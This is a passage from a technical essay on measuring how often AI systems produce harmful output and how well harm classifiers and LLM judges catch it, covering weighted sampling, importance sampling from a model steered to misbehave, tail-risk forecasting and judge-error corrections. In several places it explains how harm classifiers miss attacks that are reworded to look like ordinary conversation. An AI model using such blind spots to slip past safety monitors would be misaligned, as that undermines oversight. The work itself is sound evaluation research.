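Social media companies face an easier version of this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that companies should report precision and recall, and they simulated how much labeling it would take to estimate recall. They used a list of ten keywords to filter 1.7 million news comments, about 6% of which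 were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

The researchers then used a second classifier to score the remaining comments and divided them into bands by score. They labelled a pilot sample from each band to estimate p, and used those estimates to allocate the rest of the labels. They added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each band's count, because a band whose pilot contained nothing toxic might otherwise have received no more labels. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst were no better than random. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but cannot bias it, because human labels still determine the result.

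Saving half the labels helps when misses are common, but it isn't enough when they are very rare. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those that passed the filter, and Wei and colleagues wanted to estimate this share, p, to within 20%. Random sampling needs about 96 × (1 − p)/p labels for that, which is roughly 2,200 here. For the unflagged exchanges in the running example, it would need 19 million labels, or 19 times the size of the group. Adding more bands did not help at low prevalence in the simulation, because each band had too few labels to estimate p.

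### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its policies. The system, which Dobi and colleagues describe, measures the share of views that go to such content, so a post with a million views matters more than one with ten. It gives each post a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection. With both at zero, every post has the same chance. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the chance is proportional to views. With both at 1, the setting Pinterest uses in production, the chance also rises with the risk score. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps posts with scores near zero eligible, and a post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median.

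The chance p of picking a post on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Prevalence is then a ratio of two Hansen-Hurwitz estimates:

prevalence = sum of (views × y / p) / sum of (views / p)

With both exponents at 1, views cancel out of views / p, so each label's influence is roughly inversely proportional to the risk score. A violating post with a score of 0.1 therefore counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.9. Pinterest uses the risk scores only for sampling, so a worse scoring model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

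Very uneven weights can let a few labels dominate the estimate. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Each labelled post has a weight of views / p. With 100 equally weighted posts, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 posts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is about 4.

To set up the system for a new policy, a team first decides the smallest weekly change it needs to detect and calculates the effective sample size required. It starts with ν = 1 and tries γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days, recording the number of violating posts, the effective sample size and the width of the confidence interval. The team then raises γ until the sample contains enough violating posts, while keeping the effective sample size above the target.

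Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and drew 10,000 for labelling:

| γ | Effective sample size, as a share of labels | Width of the 95% interval (γ = 1 is 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.9 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was almost three times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few very large weights dominated the estimate.

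The effective sample size is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure precision. In Pinterest's planning formula, the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size. By that rule, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 should have made the interval about 50% wider, but it became much narrower. The formula doesn't account for the benefit of finding more violating posts. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate in another test, the interval widened by 63% while the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violating posts.

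In production, using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. It also reports that labelling costs fell by more than 90% and that results arrive about 15 times faster, but these gains come from replacing most human labelling with a language model, not from the sampling.

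The design could work for AI outputs with few changes. A chatbot exchange usually has one reader, so view counts are unnecessary and the weight depends only on risk. Pinterest also uses one sample to answer many questions, such as how prevalence differs between countries. An AI company could likewise record whether its classifier flagged each sampled exchange and use the same labels to estimate recall.

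The simulation is less reassuring about recall, because it contains almost no violating posts with low scores. Under the score distribution that Dobi and colleagues chose, only about three violating posts in a million would score below 0.1. A harm classifier, however, may give an exchange containing a new kind of attack a score near zero. Risk-weighted sampling would almost never select such an exchange, and if it did, the exchange's weight could dominate the estimate.

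### Active importance sampling

An evaluator can also improve the sampling chances as labels come in. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, developed a method of this kind for image classifiers that look for rare categories. It estimates F1, and it works in rounds:

1. Convert the classifier's scores into probabilities that each image is a true positive, using the labels so far. The conversion assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises.
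2. Use these probabilities to calculate which images would reduce the error in F1 most, and give them a higher chance of selection.
3. Draw and label a batch. The first batch has ten images, and each later batch is twice as large as the one before.
4. Estimate F1 with weights that correct for the chances of selection, and repeat.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the last few rounds. The method also estimates the variance of this average, so the evaluator can stop labeling once the result is precise enough.

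Poms and colleagues tested the method on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, treating each category as a separate yes-or-no task. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods for equally accurate estimates. With 100 labels, the variance of its F1 estimate was 0.005 (a standard deviation of about 0.07), compared with 0.003 for a random sample of 50,000 labelled images. Labels chosen for one classifier also worked fairly well for two others, with at most twice the mean squared error. That would help an evaluator compare a new classifier with the existing one, although the three classifiers tested were similar.

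Much of this efficiency comes from ignoring low-scoring images. In round i, the method samples only from the 3 × (i + 1) × n highest-scoring images, where n is the number the classifier labels positive. If the classifier flags 10,000 exchanges in the running example, the fourth round covers the top 150,000. By then the evaluator has used up to 150 labels, and the other 850,000 exchanges have had no chance of selection. If 500 harmful exchanges were among them, true recall would be at most 17%, but the evaluator could still report 100%. The method's variance estimate would not reveal this error, because it is calculated from the same restricted samples.

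Poms and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may undersample missed positives, but they found it reduced overall error when labels were few. The restriction assumes that most misses score just below the threshold. This is plausible for photographs, where a classifier may narrowly reject a pushchair that is half out of the frame, but less so for harmful exchanges, because an attacker may have reworded a request until it scored nearly the same as ordinary conversation.

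The best way to split the labels also depends on the metric. For F1 and the classifier that flags the top 1%, the formula behind the method would assign about 98% of the labels to flagged exchanges, even without the restriction. For recall, the best split is almost exactly the reverse, with most labels going to unflagged exchanges. An evaluator who reports recall from labels chosen for F1 will therefore have very little information about misses.

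Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give every case that could affect the metric some chance of selection. They prove that their estimates then converge on the true value as labels accumulate, provided the weights don't become too extreme. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint-lowest error in estimating F1 on six of seven datasets. The most unbalanced dataset had about 3,400 negatives for every positive.

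Marchant and Rubinstein also used 5,000 labels to estimate a precision-recall curve for 53,753 product pairs, only about 50 of which were true matches. Their curves stayed close to the true one, while curves from random sampling varied so much that they call those curves essentially useless. This is encouraging for recall, but the budget covered almost a tenth of the dataset, which in the running example would be more than 90,000 labels.

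More recent work has adapted these ideas to large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model that takes less compute to run to choose which cases to label. This second model can be smaller than the model under test and needs no updating as labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) covers tasks in which the model writes free text. Its method selects cases by semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning.

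Both methods direct labels toward cases where a model seems likely to be wrong or uncertain, so they may undersample a harm classifier's worst misses. If the classifier rates one kind of attack as harmless with high confidence, and the cheaper model does too, those exchanges will get few labels.

### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

Evaluators who control the AI system can make an altered version that misbehaves more often, so they don't have to wait for the original to produce harm. They sample the altered version's replies and use weights to work out how often the original would have given them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate the probability that a model will answer a given prompt harmfully.

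The evaluator makes an unsafe version of the model by computing the average difference between its internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, then adding that difference to its activations as it generates text. A judge model classifies each of the unsafe version's replies as harmful or harmless. Each harmful reply gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose that 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and that the original model was a thousand times less likely than the unsafe version to generate each of them. The estimated probability of harm is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, there would have been a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

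If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few replies with extreme weights will dominate the estimate, as happened at γ = 4 in Pinterest's simulation. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' word probabilities, or let the original model take over after the first part of the reply. They choose the combination that should give the least variable estimates.

The test covered five open models and 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get past the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. The weighted method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it needed only 500 replies to estimate probabilities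 of around 1 in 10,000.

Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are harder to trust because the comparison excluded any request for which 10,000 ordinary replies contained no harm. Small changes in wording can also change an estimate greatly. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low if users can ask the same thing in other ways.

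The method requires access to the model's weights, and a mistake by the judge can count a harmless reply as harmful or miss a harmful one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They repeatedly cut a reply short, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change using a rule that favours the rare property they are looking for. So far they have demonstrated this on a small model trained on children's stories, where the rare property was being hard to read.

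### Forecasting from the largest observed probabilities

Anthropic's forecasting method uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. For each prompt, it measures the probability of the harmful behaviour, even if the model never shows that behaviour in the test.

The method relies on a pattern in the largest probabilities. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with ten times as many prompts. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻² and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. The researchers transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten largest values, and extend it.

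In most of the misuse tests, the behaviour was writing one specific sentence with dangerous chemical or biological information, chosen because its probability is quick to calculate. With 900 prompts, the forecast for 90,000 prompts was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. But across all the test sizes, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Anthropic's method.

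These forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which won't hold if attackers learn from their failures. The line is also fitted to only ten values, so one unusual prompt can change its slope.

Tail-risk estimation and forecasting both measure how often harm occurs, not how well a classifier finds it. An evaluator could calculate recall by dividing the harm that the classifier caught by an estimate of total harm, but the estimate would have to be very accurate. If the classifier caught 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, an estimated total of 1,000 would give a recall of 9.5% instead of 95%, and an estimated total of 10 would give 950%.

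The altered model might be more useful as a source of test cases. An evaluator could run the classifier on the altered model's harmful replies and use the same weights to estimate recall on the harmful replies the original model would give to those prompts. Harmful replies that the classifier scores low would be much easier to find this way than in ordinary traffic. But there are too many replies for experts to read, so the estimate would include only harm that the judge model detects.

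## Model judges as labellers and how to correct them

A language model judge can label far more exchanges than experts can. Evaluators can compare its labels with a small set of expert labels to estimate how often it is wrong, then correct for that. When harm is rare, though, some corrections need more expert labels than evaluators would need without the judge.

### How often judges are right

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with people on 596 replies from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority view counted as the truth. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for the purpose. The others were small general models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which received a short rubric and answered yes or no. The published figures imply that about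 270 of the replies, or 45%, were harmful. The last two columns follow from that number:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | FPR | Share it labels harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 0.6% | 3% |

An evaluator would report an attack success rate of 3% or 53% on the same replies, depending on the judge. The smallest Qwen model's labels matched human labels on 57% of replies, barely more than the 55% from labelling every reply harmless.

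Part of the low recall may come from the prompts, which Gao did not tune. The general models are also small, and the comparison leaves out leading closed models. The HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the replies came from the benchmark it was built for.

A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and its much later GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. GPT-5.2 did better on one pair of chatbots and worse on another, and the two models did equally poorly on the third. These results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would label harm, because they rest on fewer than 50 comparisons per pair and preferences are more a matter of taste than harm is.

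Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. The correction works here because the classifier misses few harmful replies and its precision was measured on the same mix of replies. The correction can fail badly on other traffic. With an FPR of 16%, the classifier would flag about 160,000 harmless exchanges and 97 harmful ones in the running example, so its precision would be 0.06%. Its FPR on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, since the harmless replies in this test were all answers to harmful requests.

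### Why false positives dominate

A judge's labels follow the same arithmetic as a classifier's flags. With θ for the true prevalence, r for the judge's recall and f for its FPR:

judged share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% and the judge has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The judged share is then about 0.09% + 0.10% = 0.19%, nearly double the true prevalence. Missed positives lower the judged share by 10% of the true prevalence, and could never lower it by more than 100%. False positives raise it by about 100% of the true prevalence, and would raise it by about 1,000% if the prevalence were 1 in 10,000.

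This judge has the same error rates as the classifier in the running example. If the judge's errors were random, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.98 would score about 0.54 against the judge's labels at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

Because of this arithmetic, Pinterest's engineers write prompts for their judge that minimise the FPR, and only require recall to stay above a set level (Dobi et al.).

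### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If r and f are known, the evaluator can solve the formula for the true prevalence. Collecting the terms in θ gives judged share = f + (r − f) × θ, so:

θ = (judged share − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, (0.19% − 0.10%) / (90% − 0.1%) recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

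The evaluator has to estimate f, however, and any error in that estimate passes almost directly into the result. Suppose experts confirm that 2,000 randomly chosen exchanges are harmless, and the judge labels them too. It will wrongly flag two on average, but the actual number varies by chance. Here is what the correction gives for each possible count, assuming that the evaluator knows the recall exactly:

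| False positives in 2,000 | Chance | Estimate if the truth is 0.1% | Estimate if the truth is 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14% | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.04% | −0.05% |
| 4 or more | 14% | below zero | below zero |

At a true prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the prevalence estimate is negative about a third of the time and at least six times too high about 40% of the time. Errors in estimating recall matter much less. An evaluator who estimated recall at 80% instead of 90% would get a prevalence of 0.11% instead of 0.10%.

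Adding more labels improves the estimate slowly. To estimate a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value, the evaluator would need expert labels on about 1.9 million harmless exchanges to measure f. Labelling a random sample without using the judge would give the same precision with about 150,000 expert labels, roughly a twelfth as many.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. According to Dobi and colleagues, it applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge's estimated FPR reaches about a tenth of the judged share, or when the gap between the judge and human labellers approaches the smallest change in prevalence that a team needs to detect. It estimates r and f on posts drawn by the same weighted sampling as the main measurement, because a convenient set of examples could give the wrong error rates for what users view.

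At a true prevalence of 0.1%, this rule would leave the correction off only if the FPR was below 0.01%. Confirming that would take about 30,000 labelled harmless posts with no false positives. Pinterest's rule is reasonable for tracking changes, which a steady FPR barely affects. Since label errors mostly push the prevalence estimate up, the company treats any sudden rise as suspect. It has the judge label the same posts again and sends the positives that affect the estimate most to experts. If they find that the judge's errors caused the rise, Pinterest re-estimates the judge's error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

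### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average error without estimating r and f separately. It has four steps:

1. The judge labels a large random sample of N exchanges, and the evaluator calculates the share it labels harmful.
2. Experts label a separate, small random sample of n exchanges, and the judge labels those too.
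3. For each exchange in the small sample, the evaluator subtracts the judge's label from the expert's (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and averages the differences.
4. The evaluator adds this average to the share from the first step.

Writing s for an expert's label and j for the judge's:

estimate = average of j over the N exchanges + average of (s − j) over the n exchanges

Suppose the judge labels 0.19% of a million exchanges as harmful. Experts label 10,000 other exchanges and find 14 harmful ones, while the judge flags 23 of the same 10,000. The average difference between the expert and judge labels is (14 − 23) / 10,000 = −0.09%, so the corrected estimate is 0.19% − 0.09% = 0.10%. The expert labels alone would have given 0.14%. The judge flagged 0.23% of the expert-labelled sample, compared with 0.19% of the million, which is a sign that the sample contained more harm than usual, and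 the method adjusts for this.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. On average, the first term equals the judge's expected label, and the second equals the expert's expected label minus the judge's. The judge's part cancels, leaving the true prevalence. A judge that labelled by tossing a coin would also give the right answer on average, but the estimate would vary more from sample to sample. Its variance is:

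variance = Var(j) / N + Var(s − j) / n

When N is very large, the first term is close to zero. The second is small if the judge and the experts rarely disagree, but the variance from using expert labels alone, Var(s) / n, is also small when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the judge in the example is wrong on 0.11% of exchanges, so Var(s − j) is about 10% larger than Var(s). At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, Var(s − j) is ten times Var(s), and plain PPI would have a much higher variance than using the expert labels alone.

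A tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = expert share + λ × (judge's share in the large sample − judge's share in the small sample)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert labels. Chen and colleagues show that when the large sample is much bigger than the small one, the best λ is the harmful share of the exchanges the judge flags minus the harmful share of those it doesn't. In the example, the best λ is about 0.47 at a prevalence of 0.1% and 0.08 at 0.01%, so the evaluator in effect counts each flag as that fraction of a harmful exchange. At the best λ, the variance is never higher than with expert labels alone, but the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

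### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the tuned version if the labels are yes-or-no, experts label a random sample, and the method treats the judge as a black box. The most it can achieve depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the experts':

savings factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 1,000 expert labels with the judge are as informative as 2,000 without it. The share of expert labels saved is ρ². *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this rule to rank automatic scores for machine translation. Because ρ is squared, its sign doesn't matter, so a judge that tended to be wrong in a consistent way would be as useful as one that tended to be right.

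Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers judges that are no better than the model under evaluation. Suppose the model gets a share b of its tasks right, and the judge's verdicts agree with the true ones at least half the time but no more often than b. Then ρ² is at most one half, so no debiasing method can save more than half of the true labels, however many exchanges the judge labels. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the savings factor is at most 2/ε, which is 10 for a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes.

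For harm, a task is "right" when the reply is harmless, so b is one minus the prevalence. The theorem then applies whenever the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model produces harm. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, even a judge that is wrong only once in a thousand exchanges makes ten times as many mistakes as there are harmful exchanges. As models become safer, their judges have to become more accurate to stay as useful.

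High agreement does not guarantee any saving. In the running example, a judge that flags one exchange in 10,000 at random agrees with the experts 99.98% of the time, and its estimate of prevalence is correct on average. But its labels contain no information about which exchanges are harmful, so the savings factor is 1.

The limit is even lower when the system under evaluation is right in every case where the judge is right, and in some others. Dorner and colleagues show that the savings factor for measuring such a system's accuracy cannot exceed 1.125. In the earlier example of a labeller that is right 90% of the time and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the factor is only 1.003.

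They calculated the best possible savings on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge's answers replaced the answer key. The savings factor was below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. These judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better on the same tests, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, and both have improved.

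Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### Savings when harm is rare

Here is the savings factor for a judge with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1%:

| Prevalence | Agreement with experts | Judge's precision | ρ² | Savings factor |
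| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 98.9% | 99% | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 99.8% | 90% | 0.81 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 99.89% | 47% | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 99.90% | 8% | 0.07 | 1.08 |

As harm becomes rarer, the judge's labels match the experts' more often, but using the judge saves fewer expert labels. At low prevalence, ρ² is almost exactly the judge's recall multiplied by its precision, so the savings disappear as precision falls. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 expert labels is as informative with the judge as 10,800 would be without it, and either sample would contain about one harmful exchange. To halve the number of expert labels needed, a judge with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.007%.

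A judge helps less with measuring a classifier's recall, because the evaluator also has to find the harm that the classifier missed. The classifier in the running example misses ten harmful exchanges among the 998,910 it doesn't flag, or about 1 in 100,000. Even if the judge's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the judge's savings factor on the unflagged exchanges is only 1.008. If the two tend to miss the same kinds of harm, the factor is even lower.

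### Letting the judge choose what to label

All these limits assume that experts label a random sample of exchanges. An evaluator can do much better by using the judge's verdicts to choose which exchanges the experts read, a simple form of weighted sampling.

Suppose the judge labels the running example's million exchanges and flags 1,090, of which 90 are harmful. With a budget of 10,000 labels, experts read all 1,090 flagged exchanges and a random sample of 8,910 from the rest. The judge's FPR no longer affects the estimate, because experts have removed every false positive. The judge missed ten harmful exchanges, and there is a 91% chance that the random sample contains none of them. The estimate is then 90 harmful exchanges per million, close to the true 100. Most of the remaining time, the sample contains one of the ten, which counts as 112 and raises the estimate to about 202. If all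 10,000 labels were drawn at random instead, the evaluator would estimate zero 37% of the time.

With the best split of the labels, this design needs about one-eighth as many labels as random sampling for the same variance, a savings factor of about 8 instead of 1.08 for the same judge. The factor is also about 8 at a prevalence of 0.1%. The gain comes from choosing which exchanges the experts read, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

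Dividing the data by topic seems to help less. Dorner and colleagues treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate group, and the factor stayed below 2 in every subject whenever a weaker model judged a stronger one. When the stronger Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects.

The judge's misses are as hard to find as a classifier's. Even if none of the 8,910 unflagged exchanges is harmful, the judge could still miss up to about 340 harmful exchanges per million.

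An evaluator who chooses labels this way must also change the calculation. If experts labelled only the flags, plain PPI would estimate the judge's average error as 8% − 100% = −92%, and the corrected prevalence would be about −92%. Chen and colleagues give a general formula that weights each correction as in weighted sampling, so experts must also label some unflagged items.

### Newer methods and what they assume

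In 2026, statisticians proposed or compared several ways to combine expert and judge labels. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the judge's error rates. When harm is rare, the judge's false positive rate matters most.

Chen and colleagues assume nothing about the judge's error rates, but they require the expert-labelled exchanges to be chosen at random. Their efficient estimator replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the share of exchanges given that verdict that experts labelled harmful. They prove that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, this estimator, the tuned version of PPI and a maximum-likelihood fit all have the same variance. Plain PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan-Gladen has the highest.

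Their simulations support this. Intervals from the efficient estimator and tuned PPI were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI, and Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times wider with a judge that was right only 60% of the time. But the lowest prevalence they simulated was 10%, a thousand times that of the running example.

They also tested the methods on the chatbot comparisons, using people's choices for a random tenth of them. Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth sometimes gave 90% intervals that never contained the true win rate. The best methods' intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. But the textbook formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide using only the 41 to 49 human labels in each test. The judges appear to have added nothing, which is unsurprising given how poorly they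 predicted people's choices.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, assume that the judge's recall and FPR lie within bounds calculated from the expert labels, using intervals that should contain the true rate 75% of the time. They then find the prevalence and error rates within those bounds that best fit all the data. The bounds reduce variance, but if they exclude the true error rates, they introduce a bias that more data won't remove.

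On two public datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe model replies, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is like having 10% more expert labels. Calculating separate bounds for exchanges grouped by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 23% on the first dataset and more than 30% on the second. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

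Their analysis also shows that a small error in the assumed FPR biases the prevalence estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in the assumed recall. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that is 9,999 times as much. The bounds are also wide when there are few false positives. With two false positives among 2,000 harmless exchanges, the 75% interval for the FPR runs from about 0.06% to 0.25%. In the running example, that interval is consistent with any prevalence from zero to about five times the true one.

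Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. They convert the limit into the share of exchanges the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. They then lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's recall and FPR, and certify the model only if the judge flags a smaller share than that. The method assumes the judge's error rates are the same on the expert-labelled and judge-labelled sets, and that the evaluator chose the judge using other data.

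In experiments, the method certified unsafe models no more than about 5% of the time, as intended. With a good judge, it certified safe models more often than a test using expert labels alone, but PPI usually certified them more often still. A version given the judge's true error rates beat every practical method, so having to estimate those rates accounts for much of the lost power.

Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for their test to beat expert labels alone. For a model whose failure rate is near the limit, the condition becomes ρ² > 1/2. Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that a judge cannot meet this condition if it makes mistakes more often than the model produces harm.

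The guarantee against false certification is also only approximate, because the proof includes error terms that shrink as the numbers of harmful and harmless expert labels grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the guarantee may be unreliable when failures are rare, and suggest exact intervals in those cases. Their most prominent simulation used a limit of 25%.

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model's rate of harm is below 0.1%, using the judge with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1%. Experts label 3,000 exchanges, and the judge labels a million. Even if the model never produces harm, the judge will flag about 0.1% of its exchanges. If the recall is treated as known, this harmless model would still fail about two times in three, because allowing for uncertainty in the FPR usually lowers the flag-rate threshold for passing to below 0.1%. The 3,000 expert labels would have been enough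 to certify the model without the judge, since none of them would show harm.

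## What happens when a classifier is optimised for the proxy

Developers train classifiers on proxy labels and keep the version that scores best against them. The score then tends to rise faster than the share of harm the classifier catches. Part of this gap is luck, which disappears on new test cases. Another part comes from errors in the proxy, which recur in new cases labelled the same way. Once a classifier is in use, people who want harmful outputs change their requests, so even an accurate score goes out of date.

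### Choosing the luckiest of 20 classifiers

Suppose a team tests 20 classifiers on 50 harmful exchanges, and each has a true recall of 80%. Each catches 40 exchanges on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8, or 5.7 percentage points. Any one classifier has a 4.8% chance of catching 45 or more. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 catches that many is 1 − 0.952^20, or about 63%. The best of the 20 catches 45 on average, so the team will report a recall of about 90% for a classifier that is no better than the other 19.

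The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the winner were the only classifier tested. About 31% of the time, the winner's 95% interval lies entirely above the true value of 80%.

Testing the winner on 50 new harmful exchanges corrects the inflated score. It will catch 40 of them on average, a recall of 80%. Using a larger test set to choose the winner also helps. With 500 positives, its recall would appear to be about 83%. The inflation grows slowly as more candidates are tried. The best of 20 equal classifiers scores about 1.9 standard errors too high, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The inflation is smaller for classifiers built from the same model, because they tend to miss the same exchanges and so their scores rise and fall together.

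Developers sometimes use small test sets to guide their designs. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for attacks on language models. They developed it through about ten versions and compared many of them on 50 generated prompts. One version had an F1 of 0.87 on those prompts but 0.67 on 200 prompts from a public benchmark. A classifier that flags every prompt also has an F1 of 0.67 when half the prompts are harmful. Luck may explain some of the drop, but so may the different kinds of request in the two sets. Neves and colleagues call the small test a feasibility probe and say that it cannot support claims of statistical significance.

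For Anthropic's January 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of detectors by taking a weighted average of their scores, and they chose each pair's weight to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself. This probably inflated the results very little. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges, and their best single probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, with a standard error of roughly 0.14 percentage points. Even the best of 20 unrelated settings would look only about 0.3 percentage points better than it was, and the effect here should be smaller because neighbouring weights give nearly the same classifications. Equal weights, which can be chosen without any data, were also close to optimal for the pairs that included a probe.

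Besides choosing the weight, Cunningham and colleagues compared training methods, smoothing settings and numbers of model layers on the same exchanges. Many of those exchanges are probably variations of one another, which makes it more likely that an option scored well by chance. The later bounty programme was a fresh but rough test of the finished system.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

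A fresh test set corrects for scores that were high by chance, but not for systematic errors in the labels. If a judge labels polite agreement as harmful, it will do so on the new exchanges too, and a classifier that has learned the same error will score well again.

This is one form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

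In the regressional variant, choosing a high proxy score also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target. A team that picks the classifier with the best score against a judge's labels gets one that finds harm well but also shares the judge's mistakes. Picking the luckiest of 20 is the special case where the only error is sampling error.

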